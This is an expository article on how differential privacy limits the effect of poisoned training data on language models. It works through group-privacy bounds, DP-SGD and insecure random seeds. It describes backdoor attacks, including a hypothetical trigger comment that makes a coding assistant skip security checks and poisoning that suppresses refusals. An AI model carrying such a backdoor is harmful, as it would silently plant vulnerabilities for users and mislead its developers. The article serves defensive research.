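# Differential privacy as a limit on how far poisoned training data can change what a language model writes

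## Poisoned training data and the promise of differential privacy

A randomised procedure that computes something from a dataset is differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of every possible result by no more than a small, stated amount. Computer scientists introduced this definition in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database. Training a language model is also a randomised procedure, and its result is the model. If the training is differentially private, no one who contributes a single document, including an attacker, can change the probability of any resulting model by much. How much protection this gives depends on the strength of the guarantee and on how many documents the attacker controls.

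### Models, datasets and chance

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Multiplying these probabilities token by token gives the probability of a whole continuation. For example, if the first token has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.2 given the first, the pair has probability 0.1. For a given prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the texts that could follow, and a user sees one sample from it.

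Training is also random. Developers usually start from random parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that define the network) and feed in the documents in random order, so two runs on the same documents produce different models. A dataset therefore determines a probability distribution over models rather than a single model. Write D for the dataset and M(D) for the random model produced by training on D. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) likewise treat learning as a function of the data and a separate draw of noise. Their attacker knows the full dataset, the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the draw itself.

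### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what the trained model does. It is a practical worry because developers collect so much of their data from strangers. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues describe two routes in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). An outsider can put corrupted text on the web for a crawler to collect, or can send it directly to a system that learns from its users, as happened with the chatbot Tay.

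A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants through poisoned data and that appears when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Suppose an attacker publishes a few hundred files in which the comment "legacy harbour build" always comes just before code that skips a security check. A company trains a coding assistant on public code that includes these files, and the model learns the association. When a programmer later opens a project where the attacker has left the same comment, the assistant suggests code that skips the security check. The assistant works normally on prompts without the comment, so the company finds nothing suspicious in ordinary testing.

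The same attack works on image classifiers, where it is easy to measure. *Data Poisoning and Differential Privacy*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Mądry, Amini and colleagues, 2018), describes an attack on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The attacker takes 100 random training images, adds a small pattern in the corner of each and relabels them all "0". The resulting classifier answers "0" on 90% of test images that carry the pattern, and it still does well on clean ones. According to the notes, lowering a deep network's accuracy across the board took unreasonable amounts of poisoned data at the time. A backdoor needs less because the clean data has no examples with the trigger that would contradict it.

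### The definition

Call two datasets neighbours if one contains a single record that the other lacks and they agree on everything else. In the form that Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give it, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

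Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any event by at most exp(ε), and then add at most δ. One such event is that training produces a model that inserts the flaw when the trigger is present. When δ is zero, the guarantee is usually called "pure" differential privacy. Some authors define neighbours as datasets that differ by the replacement of one record instead of its addition or removal. Under the add-or-remove convention, a replacement counts as two changes.

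Suppose ε = 1, δ = 0, and the event has probability 1% with D′. Since exp(1) is about 2.72, its probability with D is at most about 2.72%. The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped, so the probability with D is at least 1%/2.72, or about 0.37%. A δ of one in a million would barely change either bound. The allowed factor grows exponentially with ε, so it is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1 and about 148 for ε = 5.

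An old survey technique illustrates these numbers. Dwork and Roth describe a study of some embarrassing behaviour in which each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the participant flips again and answers "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. The probability of a "yes" is 3/4 for someone who has engaged in the behaviour and 1/4 for someone who has not. The ratio is three, so the scheme is differentially private with ε = ln 3, about 1.1. A single "yes" is weak evidence against anyone, but researchers can still estimate how common the behaviour is by averaging thousands of answers.

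δ needs more care than its smallness suggests. Dwork and Roth warn that values around 1/n, where n is the number of records, are very dangerous. A procedure that publishes one record at random, complete, meets the definition (in its replacement form) with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. The equivalent for poisoning would be a training procedure that picks one document at random and lets it dictate the model's behaviour.

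*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) states that the probabilities in the definition of differential privacy are taken only over the randomness of the algorithm. The definition requires no assumptions about how the data was gathered or whether the contributors were honest. This matters little to a hospital protecting its patients, but it is essential for defending against an attacker who contributes poisoned data.

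### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training is random, but this randomness provides no known limit on how much one example can change the trained network. The standard way to get such a limit is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Goldblum and colleagues credit to Abadi and colleagues (2016). Plain gradient descent improves a network in many small steps, each of which uses gradients. An example's gradient is a vector with one number per parameter, which indicates how to adjust the parameters so that the network predicts that example better. One step of DP-SGD goes as follows.

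1. Draw a random batch, in which each training example appears with some small probability.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch separately. If g is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C and keep its direction. In symbols, replace g by g · min(1, C/‖g‖). This is the clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add noise to the sum: an independent random number for every parameter, from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σC.
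5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters a short way along the result.

If the attacker's document is in the batch, clipping ensures that it moves the sum by at most C, whatever its text. The noise has a standard deviation of σC in every direction, including the direction of that shift. With σ = 1, the shift is therefore at most one standard deviation of the noise. Someone who saw the noisy sum, knew every other example in the batch and had to guess whether the document was there would be right at most about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

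The guarantee needs both clipping and noise. Without clipping, an unusual enough document could have a gradient a thousand times longer than C, and the noise would not hide it. Without noise, the document would change the sum of gradients by a small but exact amount. Some sums would then have positive probability with one dataset and zero probability with its neighbour, and no finite ε can bound the ratio between them.

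The bell curve is also why DP-SGD has a δ above zero. Far out in the tail, the ratio between a bell curve and a slightly shifted copy of it grows without limit, so no finite ε covers every outcome, and δ accounts for the rare draws that ε leaves out. Privacy loss accumulates over the thousands of steps in a full training run, but more slowly than it would if every example were in every batch, since any one example is absent from most of them. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* lists what an analyst needs to calculate ε and δ for the whole run: the clipping limit, the amount of noise, the number of steps and the batch size.

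### Why a privacy definition applies to poisoning

Let D be the honest dataset and D′ the same dataset with the attacker's document added. D and D′ are neighbours, so the inequality holds for them whatever the attacker wrote. In privacy terms, the inequality means that the model would probably have come out much the same without your record, so it reveals little about you. The same inequality also limits how much a poisoned document can influence the model. If honest training produces a model with the backdoor 1% of the time, then at ε = 1 one poisoned document can raise this to at most 2.72% plus δ.

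*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of training spread over many users' devices, links differential privacy to robustness against poisoning. Poisoning succeeds when a few bad examples can strongly affect the learned model, and differential privacy limits how much a few examples can affect it.

Differential privacy does not require the developer to find the poisoned document or guess the trigger, which is an advantage because defences that look for bad data can miss it. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (draganover, Dur and colleagues) reports an attack that gets past even unrealistically strong defences of this kind and can plant backdoors in several families of models.

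There are two catches. First, the developer must enforce the limit itself, on the data as it arrives. Goldblum and colleagues point out that in systems which pool contributions privately, attackers can tamper with their data or updates before the pooling and use the privacy layer as cover. Second, the limit applies equally to honest and poisoned documents, so it restricts the influence of a fact that appears in one honest document as much as that of a lie that appears in one poisoned document. Dwork and Roth raise the same difficulty about auctions and votes, where a differentially private rule gives people little to gain from lying but just as little from telling the truth.

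### Where the idea came from

Differential privacy was used against manipulation soon after it was defined. McSherry and Talwar applied it to auctions, where bidders may misreport what they would pay, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007). They showed that participants have limited effect on the outcome, and so limited reason to lie, and that the protection extends to coalitions. Avigad (2008), in lecture slides on that paper, under the same title, states that with pure differential privacy, if t participants change their inputs, the expected value of any non-negative function of the outcome grows by a factor of at most exp(tε).

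The October 2017 blog post *Differential privacy and data poisoning* applied the argument to machine learning systems that learn from their users. The post has no byline, but its author appears to be Jeff Wu. It is on the site of a GitHub account that also owns the note-taking program Vimflowy, according to the software directory Ecosyste.ms, and AlternativeTo's *Vimflowy* page lists Jeff Wu as the developer.

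Wu used film recommendations as an example. The Netflix dataset has about 100 million ratings from 500,000 users on 20,000 films, or 5,000 ratings for the average film. If 1% of the users were malicious, that would be 5,000 people, enough to cancel the genuine signal on such a film, and they could pass for ordinary viewers by rating other films plausibly. Wu hoped differential privacy would stop one user, or a few, from having an outsized effect, but did not expect it to stop an attack of that size. Wu relied on the cost of creating accounts to keep the number of malicious accounts down.

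According to the post, under pure differential privacy a group of g users can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most exp(gε), which is close to 1 + gε when gε is small. With ε = 0, the group can add at most gδ to that probability, which Wu called "exactly what you'd want". But Wu noted that the attacker chooses g, so nobody can assume that gε is small. Wu added that useful algorithms with ε = 0 are hard to find, and that when both parameters are above zero, the guarantee for large groups is even weaker.

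Differential privacy must allow some multiplicative change in probabilities (ε > 0) for a model to learn anything. With ε = 0, replacing one record shifts a probability by at most δ, so replacing all n records shifts it by at most nδ. Safety requires δ to be far below 1/n, so the result of training would hardly depend on the data at all.

Wu suggested two approaches. The first is a sharper analysis of groups for particular algorithms. The second is a guarantee that holds only while attackers make up less than some fraction of all users, and other methods, such as checks on patterns of account creation, would catch larger groups. Wu left open how good a guarantee is achievable.

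Two years later, Ma and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem about learning algorithms that covers an attacker who can alter, add or delete up to k training items. They also extended it to δ > 0. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) credits them with proving that private models resist poisoning, but calls their bound loose.

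## The bound for k altered examples, applied to text

The definition of differential privacy covers a single changed record, but an attacker who poisons a training set will usually change more than one. A short argument extends the guarantee to any number k of changes. Researchers call the result group privacy because its original purpose was to protect families and other groups whose records belong together.

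### Changing one document at a time

Let D₀ be the honest dataset and Dₖ the dataset after the attacker has made k changes. Making those changes one at a time, in any order, produces a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ in which consecutive datasets are neighbours. The guarantee holds for every pair of neighbours, so it applies to each step in the chain, even if nobody trains on the intermediate datasets or knows what is in them.

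Pick an event, for example that training produces a model which inserts a security flaw when the trigger is present, and write pᵢ for its probability after training on Dᵢ. Under pure differential privacy each step multiplies the probability by at most exp(ε). So p₁ is at most exp(ε)·p₀, p₂ is at most exp(ε)·p₁ and therefore at most exp(2ε)·p₀, and after k steps

pₖ ≤ exp(kε) · p₀.

With ε = 0.5 and k = 6, the factor is exp(3), or about 20. An event that happens 0.1% of the time after clean training can then happen at most about 2% of the time.

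When δ is above zero, each step also adds δ, and the later steps multiply what the earlier ones added. After two steps the bound is

p₂ ≤ exp(ε) · (exp(ε) · p₀ + δ) + δ = exp(2ε) · p₀ + δ · (1 + exp(ε)).

After k steps the last bracket has grown to 1 + exp(ε) + … + exp((k − 1)ε). This is a geometric series with the sum (exp(kε) − 1)/(exp(ε) − 1), which gives the general bound:

pₖ ≤ exp(kε) · p₀ + δ · (exp(kε) − 1)/(exp(ε) − 1).

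*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* gives the group-privacy lemma in this form. The additive δ term stays the same however rare the event was under clean training. In the example with ε = 0.5 and k = 6, the series multiplying δ sums to 29.4, so a δ of one in a million adds about 0.003 percentage points. That is negligible beside 2%, but it would dominate the bound for an event with a clean probability of one in a billion.

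Some sources also use rougher versions of the additive term. Vadhan (2017), in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy*, corrects several uses of the version k·exp(kε)·δ and notes that the same proof allows 1/(exp(ε) − 1) in place of the factor k. In the running example these come to 121δ and 31δ, against 29.4δ for the exact sum. All three are valid upper limits, so it makes sense to use the smallest.

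The bound holds however the attacker's documents relate to each other, whether they are six copies of one file or six files that each carry a different part of the attack. Coordinating the documents therefore can't get the attacker past the bound. The bound is pessimistic because it treats each of the k changes as raising the probability of the same event by the full factor. For DP-SGD, analyzing all k changes together gives a smaller bound when k is large.

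Since k counts steps between neighbouring datasets, it depends on how neighbours are defined. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2. The accounting uses a "zeroing-out" rule, under which one dataset has a blank where its neighbour has a sequence. An attacker who fills a blank takes one step, but overwriting an honest sequence takes two, because the sequence has to be blanked first. Overwriting therefore raises the allowed factor from exp(2), about 7.4, to exp(4), about 55.

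### How far a wanted behaviour can fall

Some attackers want to remove a behaviour, such as a model's refusal to help with a dangerous request. The guarantee holds in both directions between neighbours, so the chain also works backwards, from Dₖ to D₀. This gives p₀ ≤ exp(kε)·pₖ plus the same additive term, and rearranging it gives a lower limit:

pₖ ≥ exp(−kε) · p₀ − δ · (1 − exp(−kε))/(exp(ε) − 1).

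Suppose a chat model refuses a certain request 99% of the time after clean training. If kε = 3 and δ is ignored, the lower limit on the refusal rate after poisoning is 99% divided by e³ (about 20), or roughly 5%. This limit alone does not rule out an attacker removing nearly all refusals.

Applying the bound to the event "the model does not refuse" gives a much better limit. Without poisoning, this event has a probability of 1%, and poisoning can raise that to at most 20.1%, so the model must still refuse at least 79.9% of the time. Both calculations are correct, so the defender can use the stronger one.

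*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* applies this device to a different problem, estimating a lower bound on a training procedure's ε from observed results. In its example, changing one record raises an event's probability from 40% to 80%, a ratio of 2, so ε is at least ln 2, about 0.69. The probability of the opposite event falls from 60% to 20%, a ratio of 3, which raises the lower bound to ln 3, about 1.10. The paper proves that the opposite event gives the stronger bound whenever the event's two probabilities sum to more than 1 and the increase exceeds kδ.

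Using whichever limit is better, the range at kε = 3 and δ = 0 is as follows.

| Probability after clean training | Lowest the bound allows after poisoning | Highest the bound allows after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 20.1% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 79.9% | 99.95% |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 99.995% |

At this value of kε, the bound is useful for behaviours that a clean model shows almost always or almost never. For behaviours in between, it allows almost any probability. Once the clean probability passes about 5%, multiplying it by 20 gives more than 1, and the upper limit stays slightly below 1 only because the bound also applies to the probability that the behaviour does not occur.

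### Average scores and the smallest possible attack

An attacker may care about how much damage the model does as well as whether it does any. Ma and colleagues therefore state their theorem for a cost C, which measures how far each possible model is from what the attacker wants. C might be the squared distance between the model's parameters and some target parameters, or the model's error on labels the attacker chose. For an attacker who wants only mistakes, C can be the negative of the model's error on the true labels. The attacker tries to minimize the expected cost, averaged over training runs.

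Their result for pure differential privacy is that k changes cannot bring a non-negative expected cost below exp(−kε) times its clean value. If the cost is never positive, k changes cannot bring it below exp(kε) times its clean value. This second case is easier to read with the sign reversed. Let s be a non-negative score for damage, such as the number of vulnerable functions in a program that the model writes. Then

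E[s after poisoning] ≤ exp(kε) · E[s after clean training].

The proof expresses the expected score as the area under a curve. The curve's height at each threshold a is the probability that the score exceeds a. Because each height is the probability of an event, poisoning can raise it by a factor of at most exp(kε), so the expected score can grow by at most the same factor.

With δ above zero, every point on the curve can also rise by the additive term, so the result needs a score with a maximum. If the score lies between 0 and B, the theorem gives

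E[s after poisoning] ≤ exp(kε) · E[s after clean training] + B · δ · (exp(kε) − 1)/(exp(ε) − 1).

(The last lines of the printed proof have exp(−kε) where they should have exp(kε), but the theorem is correct.) Without a maximum score, one outcome with probability δ could have a score large enough to raise the average by any amount.

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves upper and lower limits on an attack's expected score in federated learning, where many users' devices train a shared model. The privacy unit can be a whole user. A malicious user can rewrite all the data on the device or tamper with the update it sends, but a trusted server clips every update and adds noise. For backdoors, the score is the model's average loss on test inputs containing the trigger, measured against the attacker's target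 label. The loss is low when the backdoor works, so a lower limit on the expected loss limits how well the backdoor can work. The usual loss in language modelling, minus the logarithm of a probability, has no maximum, so applying the theorem would require either capping that loss or using the probability itself.

The same inequality, turned around, gives the smallest attack that could have a given effect. To change an expected score by a factor τ under pure differential privacy, an attacker must alter at least

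k = (1/ε) · ln τ

examples, rounded up. Raising a behaviour from 0.1% to 10% means τ = 100. That takes at least 47 examples at ε = 0.1, five at ε = 1 and three at ε = 2. With a δ of one in a million, the first of these minimums drops from 47 to 46.

These numbers are the fewest examples an attacker must alter, and the attacker may need to alter more. The attacks that Ma and colleagues ran did less damage than the theorem permits.

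For suppression, applying the bound to the opposite event again gives a higher minimum number of altered examples. Halving a 99% refusal rate raises the rate of non-refusal from 1% to 50.5%, a factor of 50.5, which takes at least 40 altered examples at ε = 0.1. The refusal rate itself changes only by a factor of 2, which gives a minimum of seven.

Under pure differential privacy, an expected cost that starts above zero can never reach zero, whatever k is. Ma and colleagues point out that when δ is above zero, a finite number of changes may be enough to bring it to zero. For example, at ε = 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, the lower limit on that 99% refusal rate reaches zero when k is 116.

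### From trained models to the texts they write

Training produces a model, but users see text. To carry the bound over, fix a prompt x and a set S of possible answers. Each trained model has some probability of answering x with a text in S. This probability is a score between 0 and 1, so the theorem for scores applies with B = 1. Its average over training runs is the probability that someone who trains a model, gives it the prompt x and samples one answer will get a text in S. Writing p₀ for that average with clean data and pₖ for the same average with poisoned data gives the bound for text:

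pₖ ≤ exp(kε) · p₀ + δ · (exp(kε) − 1)/(exp(ε) − 1).

The formula is the same as before, with the same ε and δ, however much text the model generates. This follows from post-processing, the property that any computation on the output of a differentially private procedure keeps the procedure's guarantee as long as it does not use the original data again. *Dual-Priv Pruning* (2025), on private fine-tuning of models that handle both text and images, applies this property to single predictions on new inputs. *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (2025) applies it to a dataset of synthetic text generated by a privately fine-tuned model.

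The prompt x can be any prompt, including one that contains the trigger. The bound also covers an attacker who studies the finished model and then searches for the worst prompt, because the search is a computation on the model. Here p₀ is the probability that the same search would succeed against a cleanly trained model. If prompts can easily get cleanly trained models to break their rules, p₀ is high and the bound guarantees little.

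S can likewise be any set of texts, such as a single sentence, every program that skips the security check, or all answers containing working malware. The bound holds even if nobody has written a program that recognises malware, though measuring p₀ would require some way to recognise it. If a clean model answers a certain prompt with working malware 0.01% of the time, then at kε = 3 poisoning can raise this to at most about 0.2% plus the additive term. When δ is above zero, bounding the set as a whole gives a tighter limit than bounding each text and adding up the results, because the sum includes the additive term once for every text, and the set may contain billions. Under pure differential privacy, both methods give the same bound.

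The set can also describe many answers together, for example "at least one of the next million answers contains malware". The factor is still exp(kε), but p₀ is now the clean probability of the combined event. If every clean model had an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing malware in each answer, p₀ would be about 63%, and multiplying that by 20 gives a bound above 100%, which rules nothing out.

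The bound does not cover some real systems because they go back to the training data after training. For example, a company's assistant might look up relevant documents in the training collection and paste them into the prompt. A poisoned document can then reach the model a second time, and the bound does not limit its effect there. The bound still holds after changes that use only the model, such as compressing it or filtering its answers, and after further training on separate data that the attacker has not touched.

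The guarantee covers only the data used in private training. If a developer takes an ordinary pretrained model and fine-tunes it privately, k counts poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, and the bound does not cover a backdoor from the pretraining data. *VaultGemma* cites the corresponding privacy problem, that private fine-tuning does not erase what a model has already memorised, as a reason for private pretraining.

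### Whole answers and single tokens

A complete answer is a single text with a single probability, so the factor exp(kε) applies to it once, whether it has ten tokens or ten thousand. The model writes one token at a time, but the training run draws its random numbers once and produces one model, and every token of the answer comes from that model. The factor therefore doesn't need to be multiplied for each token. Doing so would give exp(1500) for a 500-token answer at kε = 3, and the guarantee would be useless beyond a few words.

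The same is true of a conversation. If the user's replies depend only on what the model has written, and perhaps on the user's own coin flips, the whole exchange is a computation on the model, so the factor applies only once to the probability of any event in it.

Output length does matter for methods that add privacy during generation. The model reads private reference texts while it writes, and a randomised step protects each token it chooses. Each new token uses the private texts again, so the total privacy budget used grows with the number of tokens, as *InvisibleInk* (2025) explains. Some earlier methods can therefore generate only as much text as the budget allows. Private training uses its whole privacy budget before the model generates any text.

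For a fixed prompt, poisoning can change the probability of the next token by a factor of at most exp(kε). This holds even when someone has typed the first half of an answer into the prompt. But if the model wrote that first half itself, the probability of a particular continuation can change by a factor of up to exp(2kε), even under pure differential privacy.

To see why, let a be the opening that the model wrote and b the continuation. The probability of b given a is a ratio:

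Pr(b given a) = Pr(a followed by b) / Pr(a).

Both probabilities on the right are averages over training runs. Poisoning can multiply the numerator by exp(kε) and divide the denominator by exp(kε), so the ratio can change by a factor of exp(2kε). The second exp(kε) arises because an opening that the model wrote, unlike one that the user typed, gives information about the model. Some training runs produce models that are more likely to begin with a, and a reader who has just seen the model write a is more likely to be dealing with one of those. Poisoning can change which runs produce such models and how those models continue.

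A small example has kε = ln 2, about 0.69, so that poisoning can at most double or halve any probability:

| Answer | After clean training | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a, followed by b | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Opening a, followed by something else | 29.9% | 14.95% |
| Some other opening | 70% | 84.85% |

No probability has more than doubled or fallen by more than half. But among answers that begin with a, the share that continue with b has risen from 0.33% to 1.32%, almost four times as much. For someone who sends the prompt and waits for the full answer, the first row applies, and there the probability has only doubled. The factors for the separate tokens cannot all reach their maximum in the same direction, because the token probabilities multiply to the probability of the complete answer, which can grow by a factor of at most exp(kε).

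When δ is above zero, the limit for continuations also becomes weaker, because the additive term is divided by the probability of the opening. If the model almost never writes that opening, even a tiny additive term can make the bound vacuous. It is therefore better to define the harmful event as a set of complete answers to a fixed prompt than as a continuation of something the model has already written.

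### Which two probabilities the bound compares

Both probabilities in the bound are for the same prompt, given to a cleanly trained model and to a poisoned one. For the coding assistant, p₀ is the probability that the cleanly trained model skips the security check when the prompt contains the comment "legacy harbour build". Descriptions of backdoors usually compare the poisoned model's behaviour on prompts with and without the trigger, and the bound does not directly limit that difference.

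If the trigger is a meaningless string, the distinction may hardly matter, because a clean model will probably ignore it. But a trigger made of ordinary words can change even a clean model's behavior. Suppose a clean assistant skips the check in 0.1% of ordinary projects but in 2% of projects with the comment, because "legacy" often appears near old and careless code. At kε = 3, the bound allows a poisoned assistant to skip the check in about 40% of projects with the comment. A developer who measured only ordinary projects would apply the bound to 0.1% and wrongly conclude that the limit was 2%.

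*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses the harder case, in which the training data and the test input both change. It compares a classifier's answer to a clean input after clean training with its answer to an altered input after poisoned training. The method needs randomness at both stages, such as DP-SGD during training and random noise on each test input, and it requires limits on how much the attacker can alter both the input and the data. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images. Group privacy needs no limit on the trigger, which can be a whole page of text, because the same trigger appears on both sides of the inequality. However, it does not bound the trigger's effect on a clean model.

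The bound also compares two privately trained models, one poisoned and one not. In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) note that the experiments of Ma and colleagues make the same comparison and include no models from ordinary training. A developer choosing a training method needs results for ordinary training too, since the noise in private training can make a model worse even without an attack. If an ordinary model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and its private counterpart only 90%, the calculation has to start from 90%. At kε = 3, the guaranteed refusal rate is then 4.5%, rather than the 79.9% obtained by starting from 99%.

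## A limit on training runs, not on the one model that is deployed

The probabilities p₀ and pₖ are averages over training runs as well as over sampled answers. A company usually trains once and serves that one model to everyone. Its users see many answers from a single training run, and what they can conclude from the bound about that model depends on how much the models from different runs differ.

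For a fixed prompt that contains the trigger, q(θ) is the probability that a trained model θ responds with the unwanted behaviour. The bound limits the average of q(θ) over training runs. Xie and colleagues certify classifiers in a similar way, by averaging the model's confidence in each class over the training noise and the random choice of users. They certify the class with the highest average, although a single trained model may still assign its highest confidence to another class.

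### Two ways to reach the same average

Suppose the average of q(θ) over training runs is 1% after poisoning. Every run might produce a model that skips the security check 1% of the time, or 99 runs in 100 could produce a model that never skips it and the remaining run a model that always does.

| | Every model misbehaves 1% of the time | One model in 100 always misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first answer is bad | 1% | 1% |
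| Chance of at least one bad answer in 100 | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that the next answer is bad, after one bad answer | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that the deployed model misbehaves at least half the time | 0% | 1% |

A limit on the average applies equally to both columns. An attacker who can try many times and needs only one success would prefer the left column. A backdoor that works every time is possible only in the right column, and the attacker would need luck to get it.

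### What the bound says about a single model

The bound does limit the chance of getting a bad model, because it also covers the event that training produces a model with q(θ) ≥ t, where t is a threshold chosen in advance.

The clean probability of the event follows from Markov's inequality. If a fraction f of clean runs had q(θ) of at least t, those runs alone would contribute at least f·t to the average p₀. So f is at most p₀/t, and under pure differential privacy

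Pr[q(θ) ≥ t after poisoning] ≤ exp(kε) · p₀/t.

If a behaviour has a clean probability of one in a million, clean training has at most a two in a million chance of producing a model that shows it at least half the time. With kε = 5, poisoning can multiply that chance by at most about 148, so the chance after poisoning is at most about 3 in 10,000.

The limit is weaker for models that misbehave less often. The probability that training produces a model that misbehaves at least 1% of the time is at most 1.5%. For a model that misbehaves at least 0.1% of the time, the probability is at most 15%. At a threshold of 0.01%, the bound rules nothing out.

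When δ is above zero, the bound is tighter if we apply Markov's inequality to the clean runs first and add the additive term afterwards, because that term is then not divided by t. With k = 5, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and t = 0.5, this order gives a bound of 0.038%. Bounding the poisoned average first and then applying Markov's inequality gives 0.047%.

Markov's inequality gives a worst-case bound, reached only if all the misbehaviour of clean models comes from a few models exactly at the threshold. If clean runs produce similar models, the chance that a clean run produces one that misbehaves half the time may be far below two in a million. Under pure differential privacy, the limit after poisoning then shrinks in proportion, but with δ above zero it cannot fall below the additive term.

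The same calculation applies to the chat model that refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time after clean training. At kε = 3, its average non-refusal rate across training runs can rise to 20.1%. Dividing that by 0.5 gives 40%, so the bound allows a 40% chance that the company ends up with a model that refuses no more than half the time.

### A forecast, not a diagnosis

The figure of 3 in 10,000 is a forecast made before the training run draws its noise. Once training has finished, q(θ) is a fixed number for that model, and the differential privacy guarantee does not determine its value. Two companies could run the same private procedure on the same poisoned data, with the same correct guarantee, and only one could end up with a backdoored model.

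Evidence about the particular model therefore takes precedence over the forecast. If an engineer finds that the deployed assistant skipped the security check in nine of ten projects with the comment "legacy harbour build", the forecast is no reason to dismiss the finding. A clean result from tests without that comment is much weaker evidence. A developer could get closer to the average across training runs by training many models and letting them vote, but most deployed systems rely on one model.

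### Asking the same model many times

Drawing n answers from one model doesn't change ε, but the probability of at least one bad answer without poisoning can be as high as n·p₀. If p₀ is one in a million, that probability is up to 0.1% for a thousand answers, and at kε = 5 poisoning can raise it to at most about 15%. For ten thousand answers the bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

The clean probability is close to n·p₀ only if clean models are very similar. If one clean model in a million always misbehaves and the others never do, a thousand answers are no riskier than one, and the limit after poisoning is about 0.015%. A developer who knows only p₀ has to assume the worse case, where the clean probability is close to n·p₀.

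Near access-freeness, which Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed as a safeguard against models that reproduce copyrighted works, gives a guarantee about a particular finished model, which differential privacy does not. For each prompt, it compares the model with one trained without the work in question, and allows the probability of any answer to be higher by at most a fixed factor. But this limit applies to each answer separately, so small leaks can add up without limit. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a user who asks enough questions can still reconstruct the entire training set, even when the factor is arbitrarily close to 1. With differential privacy, the factor applies once to everything a user does with the model.

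### Prompts chosen after training

If the poisoned documents already contain the trigger when training starts, the calculation for a fixed prompt applies, but the developer needs a value of p₀ that holds for every plausible trigger.

An attacker may also plant several triggers, or no specific trigger, and then search the finished model for a prompt that works. The event to bound is then that at least one prompt on the attacker's list makes the model misbehave at least half the time. The factor is still exp(kε), but the clean probability grows with the length of the list. If each prompt has a clean probability of at most two in a million, a list of 100 prompts has a clean probability of at most 2 in 10,000, and poisoning at kε = 5 can raise that to at most about 3%. With 10,000 prompts, the clean probability can reach 2%, and the bound then exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the attacker.

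If the list contains every possible prompt, the clean probability is probably close to 1, because a user can type out the harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. Cohen faces the same problem with copyright, because a malicious user can always induce copying. Cohen therefore promises protection only to users who would rarely copy a work when using a model trained without it. Differential privacy then limits the chance that such a user copies the work when using the real model, over the whole interaction, including any prompts the user writes in response to earlier answers.

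A developer worried about backdoors can narrow the event in a similar way, for example to prompts that could occur in a normal software project and do not explicitly describe the flaw. The bound is useful if the narrowed event is rare among clean models.

### Noise the attacker cannot predict

All of these limits assume, as Ma and colleagues do, that the attacker does not know which noise the training run will draw. For an attacker who did know, training would be deterministic and the guarantee would offer no protection. Such an attacker could run the training in advance with different sets of poisoned documents and submit a set that works.

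The danger is real because computers usually generate "random" numbers from a starting value, or seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the generator can reproduce the whole sequence. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) treat cryptographically secure generators, whose output nobody can feasibly tell from true randomness, as a strict requirement for differential privacy. Of the libraries for private training that they studied, TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy offered no such generator. JAX Privacy also requires the user to supply the seed, which helps others reproduce a result but is dangerous if the seed is public or easy to guess.

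Opacus, a library for private training in PyTorch, offers a secure generator but leaves it off by default. Because the generator is slow, Opacus' *FAQ* recommends leaving it off while experimenting, then turning it on and training the final model again from scratch. In the benchmark in *High-Speed Secure Random Number Generator Co-Processors for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, switching to a secure generator made a single private training step take 43% to 530% longer. According to Prabhu and colleagues, the add-on that supplies Opacus' generator has not been updated since 2021 and does not work with newer versions of Opacus and PyTorch without modification.

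Prabhu and colleagues also describe an attack on TensorFlow Federated, a library for federated learning. The library took its random seed from the server's clock and increased it predictably each round. A participant who could estimate the server's start time to within ten seconds would have about ten million seeds to try, few enough to test them all. They present this as a privacy attack, in which the participant subtracts the noise and recovers other people's data.

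For poisoning, it matters when the attacker learns the seed. Someone who contributes documents once, before training, gains nothing from working out the seed afterwards. But a participant in federated training who finds the seed in an early round can predict the noise in later rounds and design poisoned updates to suit it.

Standard checks may miss such weaknesses. Prabhu and colleagues report that auditing tools, which test a stated ε against observed results, do not detect insecure random number generators. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, 2023) tampered with the random numbers used to compute a different kind of robustness certificate, which made it misstate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered numbers still passed the official US suite of randomness tests.

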